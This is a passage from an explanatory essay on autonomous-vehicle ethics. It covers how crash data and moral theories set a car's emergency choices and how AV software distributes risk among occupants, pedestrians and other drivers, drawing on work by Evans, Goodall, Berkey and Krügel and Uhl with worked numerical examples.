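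If that exaggeration were the same for every manoeuvre, it would not affect the car's choice, because doubling all the risks doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The error matters when it is larger for some manoeuvres than for others, which seems likely if people tend not to report gentle bumps. Suppose the passenger's true chance of serious injury from gentle braking is 4%, not 6%. With the original three options, the car then brakes gently up to a *w* of 4.5 and hard above it, and never swerves. An error of two percentage points would therefore have sent some cars towards a cyclist unnecessarily. Early slowing is much less sensitive to the error and is still the best option for any *w* between about 0.33 and 17. Designers can tolerate fairly poor data when one option is good for nearly everyone, but they need better data when the options are close.

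Naturalistic studies record the minor crashes that police records miss. Goodall uses a large American study that followed 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. After he adjusted for the drivers' ages, about three quarters of the crashes were minor. But such studies include few severe crashes. At the rate Goodall gives, the study's roughly 34 million miles would include fewer than 90, and a designer would have to divide these among all the manoeuvres and kinds of road user a car might encounter. A sensible designer would probably use police records for severe crashes and naturalistic data for minor ones, and check whether a reasonable error in either would change the verdict.

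### Choosing the theories and pricing the injuries

The tailgater example counts only serious injuries. A real car would have to compare bruises, broken bones and deaths, and crash data can't establish how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Designers therefore make ethical judgements before anyone applies a theory, when they decide what counts as harm and how much. *Autonomous Vehicle Cost Prediction Based Decision Making Framework For Unavoidable Collisions* compares four ways of calculating the cost of injuries, to suit different applications. Evans was aware of the danger in such calculations. He reminded Webster that in the 1970s Ford had found that the Pinto's rear-mounted fuel tank made fires more likely in rear-end crashes, but left the tank alone because it expected a redesign to cost more than the lawsuits.

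Somebody must also choose which theories to apply. Early slowing is clearly the best option if the designers consider weights from 1 to 10, but that result doesn't cover a designer who insists on a weight of 20, and nothing in the crash data justifies excluding him. Evans told Webster that at least one economist had proposed letting customers pay for protection, so that more expensive cars would favour their occupants more. Evans thought the proposal offended basic principles of fairness and reflected a common belief that people have a right to be saved in their own cars, "and maybe even saved first."

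Robinson later wrote about this problem in general terms in two papers, whose abstracts appear on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2024), she distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement. One is to apply a moral theory and largely ignore the details of who disagrees about what. In *The AI-design regress* (2025), she argues that designers faced with moral disagreement should avoid arbitrary choices, but that this leads to a regress. Designers who disagree about which theory to use need a method for choosing one, but they may also disagree about the method, and then they need another method to choose between those.

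The Data-Theories Method doesn't stop this regress, but it can make the regress matter less often, which is probably the method's best feature. When every seriously defended theory supports slowing early, the designers can program the car to do so without deciding which theory is right.

Agreement about the tailgater is less helpful when the designers want a general rule, because it leaves *w* open anywhere between about 0.14 and 17. In another emergency, weights within that range could lead to several different manoeuvres. The designers must then choose a weight or work through every kind of emergency separately, and three scenarios are only a small start on that. The traffic modelling that CPS-VO lists among the project's aims would have shown how often the theories disagree.

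Considering scenarios one at a time also leaves out the effects of thousands of cars following the same rule, as in Robinson's example of the cyclists' helmets. If AVs always brake gently for tailgaters, drivers may learn that tailgating an AV is fairly safe, and the 1% risk in the table will no longer be correct. The designers would have to estimate how drivers adapt, but records from before AVs were common contain little about that.

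### Related work since 2022

*Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* has only 11 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, according to the Australian National University's research portal. No later work appears to have applied the method to new scenarios or criticised it in detail.

Other researchers have combined injury predictions with ethical theories in similar ways. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) predicts the injuries from each possible collision, then applies ethical rules such as the utilitarian one of steering towards the collision with the least severe injuries. The cost-prediction framework predicts injury severity with two statistical models trained on collision data, then combines the results with utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that an agent should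 pursue its own interests. In the tailgater example, *w* is 1 under utilitarianism and infinite under egoism. With the original options, the utilitarian car brakes gently and the egoist car brakes hard, so testing only those two theories would miss that a moderately partial car steers towards the cyclist.

Engineers have also begun to account for risk in the software that plans a car's path, as in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026). The planner in the 2026 paper estimates how severe a collision would be by averaging over the other road user's possible positions, headings and speeds. It considers the risk both from the AV's perspective and collectively.

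## Who bears the risk: Evans's argument about risk distribution

The weight a car's software gives to its passenger's risk determines what the car does in an emergency. When a manufacturer puts the same software into a million cars, that weight also affects which groups of people get hurt. Evans discussed this wider effect in "Ethics and Risk Distribution for Autonomous Vehicles", the opening chapter of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (2022), an Oxford University Press collection intended to move the debate beyond the trolley problem.

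In *Autonomous Vehicles and Trolley Problems*, David Černý (2022), who introduces the part that contains Evans's chapter, describes a widespread "Trolley Pessimism". Some pessimists see no relevant similarity between trolley cases and real roads, and others doubt that anyone could program a car to follow ethical rules. Someone can care about risk distribution without holding either view. Even a perfectly realistic trolley case covers only one crash, so it can't show who gets hurt over a year of driving.

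### Small risks over many miles

In WGBH's *Self Driving Cars Get an Ethics Upgrade* (2019), Evans discussed an AV that edges closer to another driver as it overtakes a truck. Almost every such pass is harmless, but Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If these movements caused one extra death per billion miles and every car made them, about 3,000 more people would die each year. Evans said risks like this could affect both how many people die and "the kinds of people" who do.

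Noah Goodall argued in 2016 that risk management was a better framework for AV ethics than the trolley problem. A car that manages risk compares manoeuvres by their expected harm, and after a crash investigators can inspect the numbers and adjust them. Goodall also thought this approach was safer than strictly ranking things to avoid. A car that must avoid other vehicles whenever possible might speed up for a 1% chance of missing one, instead of braking and having a mild collision.

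Goodall saw that adding up risks could be unfair. He discussed a patent under which an AV with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right would move towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without having been consulted. An AV that left longer gaps behind heavy vehicles could likewise have more of its crashes with small, cheap cars, whose owners may be poorer. Goodall wanted designers to justify such designs ethically, though he did not conclude that they are wrong. He suggested using questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, such as whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it and whether they chose it.

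Evans had a similar worry about wealth. He told WGBH that AVs would probably be expensive at first, that poorer and less educated people already die more often in car crashes, and that AVs could widen the gap. WGBH also reports that some detection algorithms recognise light-skinned pedestrians better than dark-skinned ones. Evans said that AI researchers had not done enough about such biases. These biases can put one group at greater risk without any designer choosing to do so. Changing how a car weights pedestrians' lives wouldn't solve the problem, because the car can't give weight to someone it hasn't detected.

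Total deaths are not enough to judge a policy. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 20 of them pedestrians and 80 in cars. After AVs arrive, 80 people a year die, 30 of them pedestrians and 50 in cars. Total deaths have fallen by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half, so people who never ride in cars are worse off than before.

### Ethics before the crash

Participants at the project's 2019 workshop, who spoke on condition of anonymity, complained that ethicists focused too much on crash algorithms. One called for "the ethics of the crash, before the crash," such as having an AV deal with a tailgater early.

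In their account of the workshop, the organisers replied that good engineering would remove some dilemmas but almost certainly leave others, and might create new ones. Networked cars could solve the tailgater problem, for example, but small mismatches between the cars' decisions could then spread through the network, much as trades between algorithms can cause sudden shocks in stock prices.

Risk distribution matters on either view, since a car divides risk among road users whenever it sets its speed, following distance or lane position. Keeling distinguishes dilemmas in which harm to someone is unavoidable from those that arise in normal driving, such as how heavily to brake. At the workshop he argued that an AV should take more care around pedestrians and cyclists than around people in cars, because a collision at the same speed is likely to hurt them more. When the car can't identify an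 object, he thought it should treat the object as a pedestrian or cyclist if the evidence makes it reasonable to believe the object is one.

Psychologists have also begun to study ordinary driving. *Morality on the road* examines moral judgments about low-stakes traffic situations. It opens with a parent running late on the way to school when the light turns yellow and the road ahead looks deserted. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations and discusses proposals to combine ordinary people's intuitions with expert judgment when deciding how AVs should behave. Combining the two would avoid the mistake Evans and Casagrande saw in preference surveys, provided the experts could overrule a popular prejudice.

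The workshop's organisers thought the field still lacked a precise account of what AV makers owe to different road users. They cited military ethics, which includes detailed views on imposing risk, as a model.

### Fairness in mixed traffic

Berkey (2020) attempts part of such an account in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, a chapter in the same book as Evans's. He considers the period when AVs will share the road with human drivers and uses two cases to show how software could move risk from one group to the other.

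In the Cliffside Road scenario, a bus with a human driver and 30 passengers has swerved into an AV's lane to avoid an animal. If the AV stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly try to swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on board. If the AV drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely. The expected death toll is about 28 in the first case and no more than about 0.4 in the second. An AV that always put its passenger first would stay in its lane, although, counting only deaths, that choice would be justified only if the passenger's life outweighed the lives of more than about 275 strangers.

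In Country Road, a small car with two people in it has stopped partly across the road, and an autonomous SUV can't brake in time. Hitting the car would almost certainly kill its passenger. Swerving into a concrete wall would give the SUV's occupant a 2% chance of death and a 30% chance of serious injury, but would spare everyone else. The SUV could also cross the opposite lane to the far shoulder, where its occupant would probably be unhurt. But there is a 70% chance that an oncoming truck would then swerve and hit the stopped car, and if it did, a 90% chance that both people in the car would die. This option protects the SUV's occupant best but leads to 1.26 expected deaths, compared with 0.02 for the wall.

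The SUV would probably not be in a collision if it crossed to the shoulder. A database of AV crashes might therefore omit the two deaths, and a crash rate calculated from it would make the SUV look safer than it was.

Berkey proposes that firms should program AVs to distribute road risks equally among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. One such reason is that an unequal distribution would lower everybody's risk. Another may be that pedestrians pose no danger to others and cyclists pose little, so they should bear less of the risk than people who choose to travel by car. Keeling bases extra care on how easily people get hurt, so he and Berkey might disagree about motorcyclists, who are easily hurt but endanger others more than cyclists do.

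People who switch to an AV make the roads safer for others, and might claim extra protection in return. Berkey would accept that claim if AVs cost no more than ordinary cars, because anyone who still drove would be choosing to impose extra risk, perhaps because they enjoy driving. But he rejects it as long as many people can't afford AVs. His argument is weaker if cheap AV taxis arrive soon, though he expects rides to cost more than running an ordinary car for some time.

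A critic could point out that carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but endanger those in smaller cars, and that few people think this is wrong. Berkey replies that selling such cars is morally troubling, and that people overlook this because making most products safer for the buyer doesn't endanger anyone else.

Berkey takes more seriously the objection that AVs favouring their occupants could still make everyone safer than today. If buyers refused any other kind, insisting on fairness would prevent that improvement. He agrees that an unequal improvement is better than none, but he expects people to buy fair AVs once they understand how safe they are. This is optimistic, since Bonnefon's participants were much less willing to buy an AV when they imagined a rule requiring it to minimise deaths.

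Berkey also thinks each firm's duty is limited. A firm must not be the first to sell AVs that systematically favour their occupants, but once another firm has done so, it is probably permitted to follow, since holding back would no longer change who bears the risk. He doubts that many firms will resist the temptation to go first, and would prefer a law.

### What a death rate leaves out

In 2018, Evans compared human and autonomous driving in reply to people such as Elon Musk. According to Brennen, they argued that a few deaths in self-driving cars were an improvement on the more than 35,000 deaths on American roads each year. Evans objected that the toll is high partly because Americans drive so much, and compared deaths per mile instead. His figures imply 15 deaths per 100 million autonomous miles, almost 13 times the national rate.

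The deaths and the miles probably come from different sets of vehicles. The 20 million miles seem to be the distance driven by companies testing AVs, not by Teslas on Autopilot. If the calculation includes the two Tesla deaths, it should also include all the miles Teslas drove on Autopilot. Without the Tesla deaths, the only death left is that of the pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona, and the rate falls to 5 deaths per 100 million miles.

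If deaths occur independently at the national rate for human drivers, the chance of three or more in 20 million miles is about 0.2%, while the chance of at least one is about 21%. Three deaths would therefore be strong evidence that the AVs were more dangerous than human drivers, but one death is weak evidence either way. Figures from 2018 also cannot establish how safe the AVs now operating in some American cities are.

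Even a reliable overall death rate would not show who dies, which is Evans's question. The national rate combines pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles, so a fleet could have a lower rate while killing more pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. Researchers would need separate figures for each kind of road user and a comparison with human drivers on similar streets. If the figures came from the fleet's operator, someone independent should check them against the original crash reports. Researchers would also have to look for crashes like the one in Country Road, which an AV can cause without being hit.

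### Where people would position the car

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) report a representative survey in Germany on how an AV should divide risk in everyday traffic. Participants used an interactive graphic to choose the AV's manoeuvres in different situations. This avoids one of the keynote's complaints about the Moral Machine, that respondents could choose only between two outcomes. Krügel and Uhl point out that braking can't settle how to divide risk in everyday traffic. Even if Davnall is right about emergencies, a car still has to decide where to drive in its lane.

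Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* reports that participants placed the AV in the middle when the vehicles on either side carried equal numbers of people. When the numbers differed, they moved it closer to the vehicle with fewer people, even when they imagined themselves as the AV's passenger. In a follow-up study, most respondents understood that the middle position had the lowest total risk of a collision. They accepted a greater chance of a crash, including for themselves, so that fewer people would be involved.

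A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how this choice affects the people in the other cars. The AV carries one person, the car on its left carries four, and the car on its right carries one. Let *x* be the AV's position, from 0 in the middle of its lane to 1 at the right-hand edge. Suppose the AV's chance of hitting the car on the left is *k*(1 − *x*)² and its chance of hitting the one on the right is *k*(1 + *x*)², where *k* is a small constant, and that any collision injures everyone in both cars. The expected number of injuries is then 5*k*(1 − *x*)² + 2*k*(1 + *x*)², which is lowest at *x* = 3/7.

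Moving from the middle to the position participants chose reduces expected injuries by 18% but raises the AV passenger's risk by 18%. Each of the four people on the left faces about a third of their previous risk, while the lone driver on the right faces twice as much. The participants' choice was generous in that they accepted more risk themselves. But it also shifted risk onto the lone driver, which is what Goodall and Evans worry about, and people who usually drive alone would often bear that added risk.

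In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tried to build ethics into the software that chooses a car's path. Designers have to express fairness as a quantity before a planner can take it into account. One way is to add a penalty to the expected number of injuries, equal to λ times the risk of whoever is in most danger. In the lane example, that person is the AV's passenger, who would be in either collision. With λ = 4, the best position is *x* = 0.2, much nearer the middle. The lone driver's risk is then 44% higher than in the middle, rather than twice as high, but expected injuries fall by only 13%.

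### Whether fairness costs lives

The main objection to putting fairness into a car's software is that more people may die. The table adds a second program to the earlier city example.

| | Pedestrian deaths | Deaths in cars | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AVs | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Program A | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Program B | 18 | 66 | 84 |

Program B makes both groups safer than they were before AVs, but four more people die under it than under A. People in cars could fairly ask why 16 of them should die to save 12 pedestrians. Someone who preferred B on the numbers alone would have to count a pedestrian's death as more than a third worse than a death in a car.

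Berkey largely accepts the objection. In a footnote, he says that reducing deaths and injuries should take priority over equalising risk when the two conflict. This answers the charge that his principle would make some people worse off merely to bring them level with others. He also thinks serious conflicts will be unusual, because people don't know in advance where they will be in a crash. Someone may be in the AV one day and on the bus the next, so a rule that minimises total harm tends to give everyone a similar risk. One exception he gives is a person who regularly drives a particular road in only one direction.

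This reply works for people who change places, but many never do. The owner of a small car rides in it every day, and if AVs always move away from trucks, that owner bears the extra risk every time. A person who can't drive or afford a taxi is nearly always on foot. The conflict between fairness and total harm is therefore probably more frequent than Berkey suggests.

His view of pedestrians also fits awkwardly with the priority he gives to reducing harm. He suggests, without defending it in detail, that it may be wrong for an AV to swerve into one pedestrian even if that is the only way to protect several occupants from very serious harm. Not swerving could increase the total harm. He could reply that saving lives matters more than equality, but that the pedestrian's claim rests on something else: the pedestrian did not create the danger, while the occupants chose to travel in a vehicle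 that endangers others. If this is right, a city could have good reason to choose Program B despite the four extra deaths.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma offers some support for adding up expected harm. She argues that when we consider many similar choices together, artificial agents should be risk neutral, which means treating a 1% chance of 100 deaths as no worse than one certain death. But risk neutrality concerns how to handle probabilities. It allows giving some people's deaths more weight than others', so it favours Program A only if every death counts equally.

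Limiting the choice to A and B also assumes that software is the only way to protect pedestrians. One of the questions Goodall took from Hansson is whether redistribution or compensation could make a risk fairer. If a city adopted Program A and used safer crossings and lower speed limits to reduce pedestrian deaths from 30 to 18, total deaths would be 68. Both groups would be safer than before AVs, and the total would be lower than under either program alone. But a manufacturer can't build the crossings and would have to choose its program without knowing whether the city will build them.
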